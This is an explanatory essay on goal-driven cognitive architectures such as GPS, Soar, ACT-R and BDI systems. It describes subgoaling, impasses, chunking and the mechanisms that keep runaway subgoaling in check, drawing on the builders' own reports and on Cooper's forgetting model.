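# Autonomous Goal Pursuit in Cognitive Architectures: What Decades of Running Them Showed

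## What is a goal-driven cognitive architecture?

A cognitive architecture is the fixed machinery of an artificial agent, consisting of its memories, the cycle in which it chooses its next step, and its methods of learning. A programmer adds knowledge of a task to produce an agent that can act. The agent is goal-driven if it holds an explicit description of a situation to bring about, compares that description with the present situation, and creates intermediate goals when no single step will achieve the result. Researchers have built such programs since the late 1950s. The early ones worked on logic problems and puzzles, while later ones tutored schoolchildren, steered robots and flew simulated fighter aircraft. A few of these systems have been run and repeatedly revised for about forty years, so they provide an unusually long record of how a machine behaves, including how it goes wrong,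 when it pursues a goal over many steps without anyone choosing the steps for it.

### Fixed machinery, added knowledge

Langley, Laird and Rogers (2009), in *Cognitive architectures*, compare an architecture to a building and the agent's knowledge to its furniture. The architecture stays fixed and consists of the agent's memory stores, the format of their contents and the processes that work on those contents. The agent's particular beliefs, goals and skills can change. Designers disagree about what belongs in the architecture. Some architectures have a built-in planner, while others leave planning to rules that the programmer writes.

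Distinguishing the architecture from the knowledge added to it matters when learning from failures. A fault in the architecture can affect every agent that runs on it, whereas a fault in the added knowledge may be one programmer's mistake. Often nobody can say for certain which kind of fault caused a failure. After forty years of work on the Soar architecture, Laird (2022) still left open, in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, whether its agents' limited social abilities came from a gap in the architecture or in what programmers had put into it.

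Most architectures store know-how as production rules, which are if-then rules. A rule acts when its conditions match working memory, the agent's temporary store of facts, goals and choices. Suppose a system of these rules does the thinking for a traveller in Leeds who has to be at a conference in Lisbon on Monday. Working memory holds a few facts (the traveller is at home, today is Thursday) and a goal (be at the conference). One rule might be to buy a ticket if the goal is to be in a distant city and there is no ticket. When the rule acts, it changes working memory, which allows other rules to match, and the cycle starts again. Langley (2017), in *Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures*, counts this loop of matching and acting among the assumptions that nearly the whole field shares.

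Usually several rules match at once, and the architecture needs some way to choose. In ACT-R, an architecture that mainly serves to model human thought, each rule carries an estimated probability of success and an estimated cost. Langley and colleagues give the calculation that ACT-R used at the time:

utility = (value of the goal × probability of success) − cost

Suppose reaching the airport is worth 20 units. A rule for taking the train, with a 0.9 chance of success and a cost of 5, scores 13. A rule for taking a taxi, with a 0.95 chance of success and a cost of 8, scores 11. ACT-R adds a little random noise to each score and applies the rule with the highest result, so it usually takes the train but sometimes takes the taxi.

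In Soar, by contrast, every rule that matches acts at the same time instead of competing with the others, as Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues explain in *A preliminary analysis of the Soar architecture* (1991). The rules supply knowledge relevant to the choice, such as "the train is possible" or "the train is better than the taxi". A fixed procedure then weighs these preferences and selects one operator, Soar's term for a mental or physical step that the agent can propose, select and apply.

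### Means-ends analysis and the goal stack

The classic explanation of where intermediate goals come from is means-ends analysis, which Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon built into a program called the General Problem Solver, or GPS. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) gave an early account of GPS.

The program first compares the present state with the desired state to find a difference. It then looks for an action that reduces that kind of difference. GPS used a table that matched kinds of difference to useful actions. If the action's conditions hold, the program applies it and compares again. Otherwise, it makes an unmet condition a new goal and runs the whole procedure on it. GPS therefore had three types of goal (turn one state into another, reduce a difference, apply an action), and pursuing one type could create goals of the others.

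The traveller's first difference is a distance of well over a thousand kilometres, and the table lists flying for long distances. Flying requires the traveller to be at the airport with a ticket. If the traveller has a ticket but is still at home, being at the airport becomes a subgoal, a goal set up to make progress on another goal. The difference is now a few kilometres, for which the table lists taking the train. That requires being at the station, which becomes another subgoal. Walking there has no unmet conditions, so the traveller walks.

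At that moment there are three goals, and the program has to keep them in order. It usually does this with a goal stack, a last-in, first-out list in which the newest goal directs behaviour and the older ones wait. When the traveller reaches the station, the program removes that goal from the list and the airport goal takes over; at the airport, the conference goal does. Being at the conference is the top-level goal, meaning that it is not a step towards another of the agent's goals. Diagrams normally put it at the top with the subgoals below, so the newest goal is the lowest. Stacks are appealing partly because anyone who asks why the traveller is walking down the street can find the answer in the list.

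This scheme depends on some assumptions about the world. If the station's ticket machine takes only cash and the nearest cash machine is beyond the ticket barrier, the traveller needs a ticket to get cash and cash to get a ticket. Nothing in the basic procedure stops the list from growing. The traveller might also spend the taxi money on lunch, which serves one goal but interferes with another. If the organisers cancel the conference while the traveller is walking to the station, the traveller keeps walking because the current goal is only to reach the station. People handle such problems without much thought, but the builders of goal-driven programs had to find a remedy for each.

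Architectures continued to use means-ends analysis for decades after GPS. It was the main search method in PRODIGY, a planning and learning architecture developed from the mid-1980s to the late 1990s. When its rules gave no guidance, PRODIGY chose at random, followed that choice as far as it could and backed up if it failed. ICARUS, a later architecture, uses a variant of means-ends analysis only when none of its stored skills leads to the goal. It then saves the solution as a new skill so that it can skip the search on similar problems. Soar creates a subgoal whenever it reaches an impasse, meaning that it lacks the knowledge to select or apply an operator. ACT-R's developers eventually dropped its goal stack because people do not remember their own goals as reliably as a stack does.

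### The main architectures

Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016) estimate that nearly several hundred cognitive architectures exist. Their survey, *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, covers 84, of which 49 were still in active development. Most of what is known about pursuing goals over long periods comes from three architectures and one family of systems.

The psychologist John Anderson and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed ACT-R to model people. Its earliest versions date from the late 1970s. A model succeeds if it makes the same errors as human subjects and takes as long as they do on a task. In later work, the activity of its modules must also match activity in particular regions of the brain.

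John Laird, Paul Rosenbloom and Newell developed Soar at the same university in the early 1980s. Its main purpose is to build capable agents. In his memoir, *In Search of Insight*, Rosenbloom (2025) describes how Soar began. Laird and Newell had written a successor to GPS that used rules to control its search and set new subgoals when it met gaps in its knowledge. Rosenbloom added chunking, a learning method that turns the result of work on a subgoal into a new rule.

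ICARUS is a younger architecture, whose first design Pat Langley and colleagues published in 1991 but never fully implemented. The version that drove simulated cars and played solitaire dates from the 2000s. It stores skills as ordered lists of subgoals and ties every concept to something the agent can perceive. Its developers borrow from psychology, but they care more about building working agents than about matching human data.

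Belief-desire-intention (BDI) systems have different origins. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in the 1980s that an intention is more than a strong desire, because it commits a person to a course of action and rules out others. At about the same time, Michael Georgeff, Amy Lansky and others at the research institute SRI International turned related ideas into software, the Procedural Reasoning System. A BDI agent selects some of its desires as intentions and follows plans to achieve them. Much of the work on these agents concerns how long they should keep an intention. Their builders were engineers who wanted agents that worked and had little interest in whether people think that way.

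Modelling people and building agents differ in emphasis. ACT-R emphasises the first and Soar the second, but Laird (2022) points out in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* that ACT-R has also done a fair amount of work running agents in the real world, and Soar a fair amount modelling human behaviour. The emphasis still changes what counts as a failure. A psychologist wants a model of a distracted office worker to lose track of its goal as often as real office workers do, but the same lapse is a bug in a simulated fighter pilot.

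### Whose goals, and what "autonomous" meant

In nearly all of these systems, the designer supplied the top-level goal. Soar, for example, has no predefined structure for goals. A goal is whatever the programmer's rules or a message from outside place in working memory. The architecture creates subgoals automatically, but they serve a goal that came from a person. In some agents that person is a user. Rosie, a Soar agent that takes instruction in restricted English, has learned more than 60 games and puzzles from a teacher who explains, among other things, what counts as winning. But Rosie's designers had decided beforehand that it would do what its teacher asked.

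Goal reasoning is the study of where an agent's goals come from and how the agent manages them over time. As late as 2017, Langley listed it among the topics the field had given little attention. There are a few interesting exceptions.

"Autonomous" had a narrower sense than the word suggests. Laird's introduction to Soar calls its agents completely autonomous, meaning that no human controls them directly. People can influence an agent only through what it perceives, for example by talking to it, and the agent selects its own steps. Some Soar agents have run for 30 days without interruption, which is good evidence of stability but doesn't show that they did useful work towards a goal throughout. The agents' autonomy in carrying out tasks also did not extend to learning new ones. Laird concedes that Rosie does not get far without close human guidance, and that large gaps remain before agents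 can learn new tasks "without heavy human supervision".

### What the evidence consists of

Readers used to medicine or experimental psychology will find the evidence on these systems odd. There are controlled experiments, and those that compare a model with people can be quite exact. In one, a Soar model took a word test in which the prompts "swiss", "cake" and "cottage" call for the answer "cheese". The best version of the model accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in how hard people found the problems. The fit is impressive, but the test measures retrieval from memory, and an agent could pass such a test and still lose track of what it was doing in a long task.

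Builders judged an architecture mainly by whether it worked as they hoped, how wide a range of behaviour it covered, how simple it was and how much insight it gave. Controlled experiments made up a small part of the evaluation, according to Rosenbloom's memoir. Rosenbloom writes that they seemed at times like afterthoughts done for publication, but adds that this is an exaggeration, since the experiments did teach something. Several workshops and papers tried to set up a more rigorous way to evaluate whole architectures, but in Rosenbloom's judgement none truly succeeded.

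Much of the rest consists of demonstrations and reports in which builders describe an agent, the task it carried out and what they had to change along the way. The largest such case is TacAir-Soar, a set of simulated pilots with more than 8,000 rules that flew in military training exercises. Reports from a deployment like that are stronger evidence than results on a laboratory puzzle, because the designers did not control everything that happened. But there is seldom a comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much of the result is due to the architecture and how much to years of careful rule-writing by experts.

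Most reports on cognitive architectures come from the people who built them. The review *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (2025) gives several examples from architectures that monitor their own processing. The developers of two of them, Metacat and ALMA 2.0, assessed their systems by discussing what each could do that its predecessor could not. The evidence for a third, CARINA, includes a single case study in which the system detected that one of its own processes was taking an abnormal amount of time. Such work can show that a mechanism works at least once, but not how often it fails. Outsiders cannot always check the results, either, since Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that many publications leave out technical details needed for replication. ACT-R and Soar are better placed than most because many groups other than their makers have used them and had the chance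 to find their faults.

In a self-assessment of Soar, Laird rates it on fifteen capabilities that a general agent should have, giving eight a "yes", five a "partial" and two a "no". Flexible, goal-oriented behaviour receives a "yes". But Laird also writes that researchers tend to demonstrate a capability in a few tasks and treat this as proof that it will hold in all of them, and that a harsher judge would mark many of the items "partial" at most. This admission deserves more trust than the ratings because Laird had good reason to leave it out.

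Outright failures are harder to find in print. Before Soar, Newell's group spent years on the Instructable Production System, which was supposed to learn factory scheduling from instructions in English. Rosenbloom, who worked on it, recalls that the project produced one paper announcing the plan and another, five years later, looking back on what Newell called a classic failure, with no paper reporting results in between. For everyday faults, the best sources are often manuals, tutorials, programmers' guides and the safeguards that builders wrote into the software. The author of a manual has little reason to hide a problem that every user will soon encounter. A warning in a manual can establish that a fault was real and familiar, but not how common it was.

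## How does an architecture set its own subgoals?

GPS set subgoals mainly because the action it had chosen was not yet possible. A program can also get stuck because two actions look equally good, or because it has chosen an action but has no instructions for carrying it out. Soar's designers wanted one mechanism to cover all of these cases. In Soar, any decision that the agent cannot make with the knowledge at hand can become a subgoal, including decisions about how to go on solving the problem. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1987), in *Soar*, call this property universal subgoaling. They also make the stronger claim that the architecture can create all the subgoals itself, and only in response to impasses, without the programmer writing any instructions to create them.

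### The decision cycle

Soar's impasses arise during its processing cycle, which the current manual divides into five phases. In the input phase, new data from the agent's sensors enter working memory. In the proposal phase, rules interpret the data, propose operators and compare them. One rule's output can cause another rule to match, so this phase continues until no more rules match. In the decision phase, a fixed procedure selects an operator. In the application phase, rules that test for the selected operator carry it out, either by changing working memory or by writing a command for the agent's motors. The output phase sends any such commands to the outside world.

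The rules influence the decision only through preferences. A tutorial from Soar (2016) gives an example in which the agent has to paint some white blocks red. One rule proposes painting a block any colour it does not already have. Another gives a "best" preference to any operator that uses red paint. Other preferences mark an operator as rejected, as better or worse than another, or as indifferent, meaning it is as good a choice as its rivals.

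The decision procedure contains nothing specific to paint or blocks. It discards the rejected operators, then any that are worse than another candidate, and then gives priority to those marked best. If one operator remains, Soar selects it. If several remain and the rules have marked them all as indifferent, meaning that the choice doesn't matter, Soar picks one at random. If several remain without being marked this way, Soar reaches an impasse because the rules don't determine which one is right.

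### The impasses

The manual lists these ways for a decision to fail:

- State no-change: no rule proposes an operator, or other rules reject every operator proposed.
- Tie: rules propose several operators, and the preferences are not enough to choose between them.
- Conflict: the preferences contradict each other. One rule prefers the first operator to the second, for example, and another prefers the second to the first.
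- Constraint failure: the rules insist on two different operators at once, or both require and prohibit the same one.
- Operator no-change: Soar has selected an operator, but no rule carries it out, or the same operator is still in place at the next decision.

Laird sorts impasses more simply, by whether the agent lacks an operator to consider, a way to choose one, or a way to apply its choice. The 1987 version of Soar had slightly different categories, with a separate impasse for when rules had rejected every option.

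An impasse can occur when nothing is wrong. If a robot's arm takes two seconds to reach a block, the operator that started the movement stays selected for many cycles. Soar registers this as an operator no-change impasse, and the right response is usually to wait.

### Substates and their results

When Soar reaches an impasse, it creates a substate. At first this contains little more than the type of impasse, any operators involved and a link to the state above, called the superstate. Rules then propose operators for resolving the impasse, preferences rank them and the decision procedure selects one, as usual. If that leads to another impasse, Soar creates another substate below the first, and so on. Rules in a substate can read everything in the states above, but sensor input and motor commands must pass through the top state, where other rules can monitor them.

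Most of what happens in a substate is scratch work. A result is any fact or preference that rules create in the substate and that attaches to a state above it. For example, an agent choosing between two moves might imagine the table after each one. The imagined tables are scratch work, but the conclusion that the first move is better is a result because it concerns an operator in the superstate.

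The impasse ends as soon as the results allow Soar to select a new operator in the superstate. Soar then removes the substate and every substate below it, keeping only the results. It doesn't need a rule to mark the subgoal as complete. In each cycle Soar works through its states from the top down, so a change high in the stack can end all the work below it at once.

The change may also come from outside. In the manual's example, an agent is deliberating about whether to put block A on block C or block B on block C when a child throws block A out of the window. The question no longer matters, so Soar drops the substate and learns nothing from it. (A harder case, in which a substate continues to rely on a fact that has stopped being true, gave Soar's developers much more trouble.)

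Newell and colleagues point out that Soar's architecture represents that a subgoal has ended, but not whether it succeeded or failed. Soar removes a substate in the same way whether the agent has worked out how to apply an operator or has given up and rejected it. If the difference matters, the programmer has to write rules that record it.

### A tie in the blocks world

The manual's standard example is a table with three blocks, A, B and C. The goal is to stack them with A on top, B in the middle and C at the bottom. Six moves are possible at the start, since each block can go on either of the other two. The manual's program marks all six as indifferent and picks one at random. The Soar tutorial *Planning and Learning* shows the effect of deleting the indifferent preferences in a water-jug puzzle. The same change to the blocks program produces a six-way tie.

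Soar creates a substate for the tie. General-purpose rules that come with Soar propose six new operators there, one to evaluate each move. The rules mark these operators as indifferent, because otherwise Soar would face a tie over which move to evaluate first, then a tie over how to settle that tie, and so on.

Suppose Soar first evaluates moving A onto B. No rule can give the value of that move directly, so the evaluation operator can't be carried out, and Soar reaches an operator no-change impasse. It creates a second substate below the first and copies the blocks into it so that it can try the move without disturbing the originals. Soar then moves A onto B in the copy, and a rule scores the outcome.

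The programmer has to supply the scoring rule. Newell and colleagues used a simple one for the eight puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a small board. A move scored 1 if it put a tile in its final position, −1 if it took a tile out of its final position, and 0 otherwise. For the tower, a block is in its final position if it and every block beneath it are where the goal requires. C therefore starts in its final position, and the six moves score as follows.

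| Move | Effect | Score |
|---|---|---|
| B onto C | B reaches its final position | 1 |
| A onto B | A is on the right block, but B is not yet on C | 0 |
| A onto C | A is on the wrong block | 0 |
| B onto A | B is on the wrong block | 0 |
| C onto A | C leaves its final position | −1 |
| C onto B | C leaves its final position | −1 |

Each score is a result, since it attaches to the first substate. When a score arrives, Soar removes the second substate and moves on to the next evaluation. Once all six scores are in, rules compare them and create preferences for B onto C over each of the other moves. These preferences are also results, because they concern operators in the top state. The decision procedure can now select B onto C, so Soar removes the first substate and makes the move in the top state.

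Soar now reaches another tie, among three possible moves: A onto B, B onto A, or B back to the table. If it happens to evaluate A onto B first, a rule detects the finished tower and gives the move a "best" preference. This breaks the tie, so Soar never evaluates the other two moves.

Without a scoring rule, Soar would have to keep looking ahead through one tie after another until it happened to reach the finished tower. The stack of substates would grow with every simulated move.

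### What chunking adds

So far Soar has learned nothing, and it would go through the same six evaluations if someone put the blocks back on the table. Chunking prevents this. Whenever a substate produces a result, Soar traces back through the rules that led to it and collects the facts from the states above that those rules tested. These facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the result becomes its action. For the preference of B onto C over C onto A, the new rule would say roughly this:

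> If the goal is to have block A on block B and block B on the table, and B is already on the table, then a proposed operator that would put A on B is better than one that would take B off the table.

The letters A, B and C do not appear because the scoring rule compared only positions. Similar rules cover the other moves. The next time the agent faces this arrangement, the new rules match during the proposal phase, as soon as other rules have proposed the six moves. They create the preferences before the decision procedure runs, so the tie impasse does not recur and Soar creates no substate.

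Soar adds each rule as soon as the result appears, so a rule can help later in the same problem. On one eight-puzzle problem, Newell and colleagues found that Soar examined 20 states without chunking, 15 with chunking, and 10 when it solved the problem again. They saw a larger effect in R1-Soar, a partial reconstruction of R1, the program that Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure its computers. One configuration task took 1,731 decisions without chunking, 485 with chunking, and 7 on a repeat.

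The last of these figures comes from repeating an identical task, so it is less impressive than it looks. In a later test, a more knowledgeable version of R1-Soar was given 15 different computer orders, and chunking reduced the number of decisions by an average of only 14 per cent the first time through. Most of that reduction came from rules that Soar learned and reused within a single order. Little carried over from one order to the next, and some of what did made performance worse. These results are good evidence that chunking removes repeated work, but weaker evidence that it helps an agent with tasks it hasn't seen.

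Chunking can also preserve mistakes. The tutorial demonstrates this with the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river without cannibals ever outnumbering missionaries on either bank. Soar worked out that sending one missionary across alone from a bank with two of each would be fatal. But the rule it learned didn't check whether a cannibal was going too, so it also ruled out a safe crossing that the solution needed. The tutorial has the programmer fix this by rewriting the rule that carries out a crossing.

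In the same puzzle, a rough scoring rule (count the people who have reached the far bank) helped Soar when chunking was off and hurt it when chunking was on. The score was sometimes wrong, and chunking turned its errors into permanent rules.

The current version of chunking is much better at finding the right level of generality. According to Soar's *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, an agent that does arithmetic learned 1,263 rules under the older method and needs only 8 under the newer one. Laird writes that the newer method ensures a rule is correct relative to the reasoning in the substate. If that reasoning was faulty, the rule will be too. Soar now comes with chunking switched off by default. Learned rules also add computation, since Soar has to match them all.

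### Breaking a task into parts

Soar also uses the operator no-change impasse to break an abstract operator into smaller steps. For example, a simulated fighter pilot might select the operator "intercept". No single movement of the controls intercepts an aircraft, so no rule can apply the operator directly. Soar reaches an impasse and creates a substate, where other rules might propose turning towards the target, closing the distance and preparing a weapon. If any of these are also too abstract to apply directly, Soar creates further substates until it reaches actions it can perform with the controls.

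Laird gives the example of a household robot with the operator "fetch". In the substate, rules propose remembering the current location, finding the object, going to it, picking it up and returning. They propose each step when the situation calls for it, so the robot doesn't have to follow a stored list in order, and it can plan or consult its memory along the way.

R1-Soar is a more substantial case. An extended version covered about a quarter of what R1 did and had 34 operators. Rules could apply 26 of them directly, while the other eight were complex enough to need substates. The original R1 relied on about 321 subtasks that its programmers had defined in advance. The counts are not directly comparable because R1-Soar covered less, but they illustrate the difference in approach.

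In other architectures, the programmer writes the subgoals. In the versions of ACT-R that had a goal stack, a rule could push a new goal onto the stack, and a later rule would pop it off. A model of a child adding two long numbers might have one rule that pushes the goal of adding the units column and another that pops this goal once the answer is written down. In BDI systems, subgoals are usually steps in a plan. A plan for delivering a parcel could include the steps "be at the depot" and "be at the customer's address". When the agent reaches one of these steps, it looks for another plan that achieves it.

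In both cases the subgoal exists because a programmer foresaw the need for it, whereas nobody had to foresee the tie between the six block moves. The contrast is less sharp for a task like fetching. Soar creates the substate automatically, but somebody still has to write the rules that propose finding the object and going to it, unless the agent can learn them. Without such rules, Soar creates a substate that it cannot fill. BDI agents also have some flexibility, because they can choose between several plans for the same goal while running.

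### The case for impasses

Newell and colleagues reasoned that every difficulty comes down to not knowing what to do next. Soar's decision procedure succeeds only when the available knowledge is adequate, so a failure means that knowledge is missing, and the architecture can detect the failure without understanding the task. The procedure can fail in only a few ways, called impasses. If the argument is right, these are enough to produce every kind of subgoal that an agent needs.

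Soar's designers also saw practical advantages in having the architecture create subgoals. Few AI systems of the time could drop a subgoal the moment it became unnecessary, because checking every active goal took too much computation. Soar could do this with little computation because the architecture had created each subgoal and kept a record of the decision it served. Impasses also showed where learning would be useful, since they occurred exactly where the agent lacked a rule.

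However, an impasse reveals missing or contradictory knowledge, not false knowledge. An agent whose rules all favour the wrong operator selects it without reaching an impasse, so it never sets a subgoal to reconsider the choice. This happened in the tests of R1-Soar, where some learned rules were too general and sent the search down the wrong path. Soar recovered, but lost time.

Not every goal came from an impasse. In the eight-puzzle run, the top-level goal was in working memory from the start. Newell and colleagues listed the idea that all goals come from impasses among eleven hypotheses about general intelligence, and they conceded that they had sampled Soar's intended range of tasks "unsystematically". They had little confidence in their way of handling conflict impasses because they had little experience with them. Soar also needed 52 general-purpose rules to behave sensibly when it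 had no specific knowledge of a task. Without these or other suitable rules, it could fall into an endless series of impasses.

The 1987 report on Soar also acknowledged other limitations. Soar could look ahead to choose a move, but it could not yet do the deliberate planning that specialised AI planners did. It could not take on a new task by itself or invent a new way of representing one. It could not recover from a learned rule that was too general, and it did not interact with an external environment.

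Work on the last two problems soon followed. *Robo-Soar* (1991) connected Soar to a camera and a Puma robot arm, and combined planning, learning and reaction to events without adding special modules to the architecture. Laird, Yager and colleagues describe in *Learning in Tele-autonomous Systems using Soar* how the same system learned simple block-moving tasks with a person's advice and then performed similar ones alone. It could also correct faulty knowledge, but it relied on a person's advice about which features of the situation were relevant.

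## Why did subgoaling run away, and what stopped it?

Soar creates a substate when it cannot make a decision, but nothing guarantees that it can make the next decision inside that substate. Substates can therefore pile up without end. An agent can also solve the same few subgoals repeatedly without getting closer to the goal above them. Both are forms of runaway subgoaling, and a safeguard against one often doesn't prevent the other. Soar's developers also found a problem that was invisible in the goal stack. Subgoals ended successfully, but the rules Soar learned from them made the agent slower.

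### Subgoals without end

Suppose a Soar agent has a goal in working memory and no rules that apply to it. No rule proposes an operator in the top state, S1, so Soar reaches a state no-change impasse and creates a substate, S2. The agent has no rules for dealing with the impasse either, so the decision in S2 fails for the same reason, and Soar creates S3, then S4. The stack grows by one state with every decision, and each new state has less to do with the original task.

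An agent with hundreds of good rules can end up no better off than one that knows nothing if it meets a situation that none of its rules covers. A spelling mistake in one rule's conditions may be enough to cause this, because the rule will then never match.

Soar therefore limits the depth of the stack "to prevent getting stuck in an infinite recursive loop", according to its manual. This can happen, for example, when an agent accidentally drops into state no-change impasses. The manual's tables of settings give a default limit of 23 states, while its explanatory text gives 100. Both are well above the three or four goals that Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990) describe as typical in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*.

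With the limit at 23, the agent in the example would stop after about two dozen decisions. Halting it keeps it from filling the computer's memory, but it still can't choose what to do next, and any useful work in the upper states stops too. Looking many moves ahead also builds a deep stack, so the limit can halt an agent that is working properly. And an agent that keeps repeating the same steps four states down never reaches the limit.

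### Rules for when nothing else applies

Early versions of Soar also came with default rules meant to keep the agent going. *Soar User's Manual* (Laird, 1986) describes how they worked. At that time, an agent working on a subgoal first had to choose a problem space, meaning a set of states and operators to search. If no rule could suggest one, Soar reached a second impasse. The default rules treated this as a sign that the agent had no knowledge of how to resolve the first impasse, and they rejected the most recent choice in the context above so that the agent could try another candidate. If there wasn't one, they rejected the choice before that, and so on upwards. If they reached the top-level goal and there was nothing left to reject, they halted Soar.

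When candidates tied, the default rules proposed comparing them, as in the blocks example, and gave them all a "worst" preference if that failed. If the agent had selected an operator but couldn't apply it, the rules searched for a way to bring about a different situation, much as GPS would have done. This design assumed that the situation was the obstacle. Laird notes that an operator might also not apply because its description is incomplete or because it is too complex for rules to carry out directly. The default rules could not help in either case, because the solution depended on the task. They also gave the lowest preference to the problem spaces they proposed, so that any task knowledge the programmer had supplied would override them.

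Unlike the depth limit, these rules give the agent something to do next, but it is a guess. Suppose a robot can't open a locked door because it has no rule for turning a key. Rejecting the operator "open the door" may usefully lead it to another entrance. If there is no other entrance, the robot will reject the decision to enter the building, then the decision before that, and eventually halt even though it is holding the key. The rules also treat the latest choice as the bad one. If the real mistake was ten choices earlier, the agent may have to work through the alternatives to all the later choices before reaching it.

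After a halt, a programmer has to supply the missing knowledge. Soar has two commands that let a rule stop the agent. After "halt", the agent cannot run again until someone reinitialises it, which keeps its rules but clears working memory, including the whole goal stack. After "interrupt", it can continue from where it stopped. In *Debugging guidance*, Marinier advises Soar programmers to use "interrupt" almost always. Marinier also suggests writing rules that check the programmer's own assumptions. For example, a rule might interrupt the agent and print a message if working memory contains two objects where there should be only one. Such a check can catch a fault long before the stack is 23 states deep, but only if the programmer anticipated that fault.

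### Waiting, and loops inside a decision

Sometimes an agent has no operator to propose because there is nothing to do yet. For example, a simulated pilot on patrol doesn't need a subgoal when its radar screen is empty. Soar has a setting for such cases, off by default, that makes the agent wait instead of reaching a state no-change impasse. Soar then repeats the decision cycle without creating a substate until something changes.

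The drawback is that Soar then treats an agent that has nothing to do the same way as one that doesn't know what to do. If a rule is missing, the agent waits until something changes, with no growing stack to reveal the problem. It also learns nothing, because chunking needs a substate. The setting doesn't affect other impasses, so ties and operators that the agent can't carry out still produce substates.

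Another kind of loop doesn't involve subgoals. The proposal phase ends only when no more rules match, and some sets of rules keep matching forever. One rule might add a fact that stops the same rule from matching. Soar then withdraws the fact, the rule matches again, and the fact comes back. Tambe and colleagues give the example of a rule that adds 1 to a count and then matches the new count, so it keeps counting and Soar never reaches a decision.

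Soar handles this by limiting each phase to 100 rounds of rule matching, called elaboration cycles. When a phase reaches the cap, Soar prints a warning and moves on to the next phase, even though some rules have yet to fire. This gets the agent out of the loop but may leave it with only some of the relevant preferences, so it could select an operator that a later rule would have rejected. The faulty rule also remains and can use up another 100 rounds in the next decision. Some agents without bugs reach the cap too, because they need more than 100 rounds by design. The manual tells programmers to treat the warning as a possible sign of a bug and to raise the cap if there isn't one.

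### The same subgoal again

GPS's developers had already met the problem of repetition, and they added two checks as they refined the program. The first dropped any new goal that duplicated one GPS had already created. The second used a ranking of differences by difficulty. It rejected any subgoal that involved a harder difference than the one GPS was trying to remove, on the principle that a step towards a goal should be easier than the goal itself.

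The first guard deals with the traveller who needed a ticket to get cash and cash to get a ticket. The second time getting a ticket came up as a goal, GPS would detect the duplicate, abandon that approach and look for another. This works only if the program describes the goal the same way both times. The ranking depends on how well somebody has ordered the differences, and it can rule out a good solution that requires a difficult intermediate step.

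Soar's early guards against repetition were less strict. One default rule stopped the agent from applying the same operator to the same state twice in pursuit of the same goal. In the eight puzzle, Newell and colleagues added a rule that gave a "worst" preference to any move that would undo the previous one. This discouraged sliding a tile back and forth, but not a longer series of moves that returned to the starting position. To escape those longer loops, they relied on Soar picking at random when it had no other basis for choosing between moves. It would eventually leave any loop, but after an unpredictable number of moves.

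All of these guards rest on the assumption that repeating a subgoal is wasteful, but in some systems an agent has to repeat one because it has lost the answer. Cooper (1996), in *Perseverative Subgoaling and Production System Models of Problem Solving*, studied perseverative subgoaling, which means successfully solving the same subgoal more than once. It was already familiar from search problems, in which people work through a line of moves, return to the start and repeat some of them. Cooper argued that it also happens in tasks with no search, such as adding long numbers in one's head, because people forget the result of a subgoal before using it. Cooper acknowledged that evidence from people was scarce.

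The idea came by accident, from a version of Soar that Cooper and colleagues had modified to forget things because they doubted that a model of human thought should have unlimited working memory. On each cycle, each record of a rule firing had about a 1 in 500 chance of disappearing, along with whatever that rule had added to working memory. The modified Soar occasionally solved a subgoal again and carried on, but more often it broke down and never recovered. Cooper traced many of the breakdowns to Soar's default rules, which were written as if the presence of one fact in working memory guaranteed the presence of certain others. That was true in ordinary Soar, but the modified version could lose one fact and keep the rest.

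Cooper then built a simpler model that could recover. It had three properties:

- It could repeat a rule's action if the result of that action had disappeared.
- Each rule added no more than one item to working memory, and its conditions listed everything it relied on.
- The model could not forget why it was working on a subgoal, although it could forget the answer.

Cooper claimed that no simpler system would do, but not that these were the only properties that could produce the same behaviour.

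In one run the model added 895 and 267 without writing anything down. Each forgettable item had a 3 per cent chance of being lost in each cycle. The model added the units column in cycles 4 to 10 and the tens column in cycles 15 to 22. By cycle 25 it had lost the units answer, so it added that column again, which took until cycle 31. It then added the hundreds and finished at cycle 49 with the right answer, 1,162.

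A guard like GPS's, which rejects duplicate goals, would have made things worse here. The goal of adding the units column in cycle 25 exactly duplicates an earlier one, but rejecting it would leave the model without a digit it needs. Repeating the subgoal solves the problem, as long as the agent doesn't have to do it too often.

Forgetting slows the model much more on longer tasks. With a 10 per cent chance of loss per cycle, it increased the average solution time by a factor of 1.6 for sums with two columns, 3.2 for three and 13.5 for four. With more columns, the model has more results to hold and more time in which to lose them. It may also lose the result for one column while redoing another.

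The model finished sooner when it could store results where they did not decay. When Cooper let it record each column's answer in such a store, as a person might on paper, four-column sums at the 3 per cent rate took an average of 47.1 cycles over ten trials, compared with 59.1 without the record. The times also varied much less. This seems the most useful finding for anyone building an agent, but it rests on only ten trials of one arithmetic task, and Cooper did not compare the model's times with people's.

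The model almost always finished, but it sometimes got the sum wrong. If it forgot a carried digit, it continued as if there had been nothing to carry. These errors were more common in longer sums. Cooper could have prevented them by having the rules treat a missing digit as a forgotten one, but chose not to because people appear to make the same mistake. An agent that recovers from repeated subgoals may still have lost information without noticing.

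### Searching without a stack

Some researchers wondered whether an agent needed a large goal stack. A stack can hold as many intermediate states as a search requires, so a program can easily search exhaustively, which is very unlike anything people do in their heads. Howes (1993), in *Recognition-based Problem Solving*, also pointed out that a goal stack doesn't detect loops unless someone programs a special test to compare the states on it.

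Howes proposed a class of problem solvers with no goal stack. The agent's working memory contains the task, the current state, the available operators and the operator it has just used. Whenever the agent leaves a state, it learns a rule for recognising that state later, and a similar rule for each operator it has tried there. These rules keep a record of the search in long-term memory, so the agent doesn't have to hold it all in working memory.

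Howes traced an example in which an agent explores a network of locations, seeing only one at a time. It starts at U and has to find A. It goes to B, then to F, and then happens to choose a path that leads back to U. Using a rule it learned at the start, it recognises U and detects the loop. It returns to F and learns to reject the path it has just tried. Another path from F leads to A. On its second attempt, the agent considers only paths it has tried before, leaves out the rejected one and goes directly from U to B to F to A. Howes's agent never held more than one state at a time, whereas a stack-based agent would have held up to four in this small network and more in a larger one.

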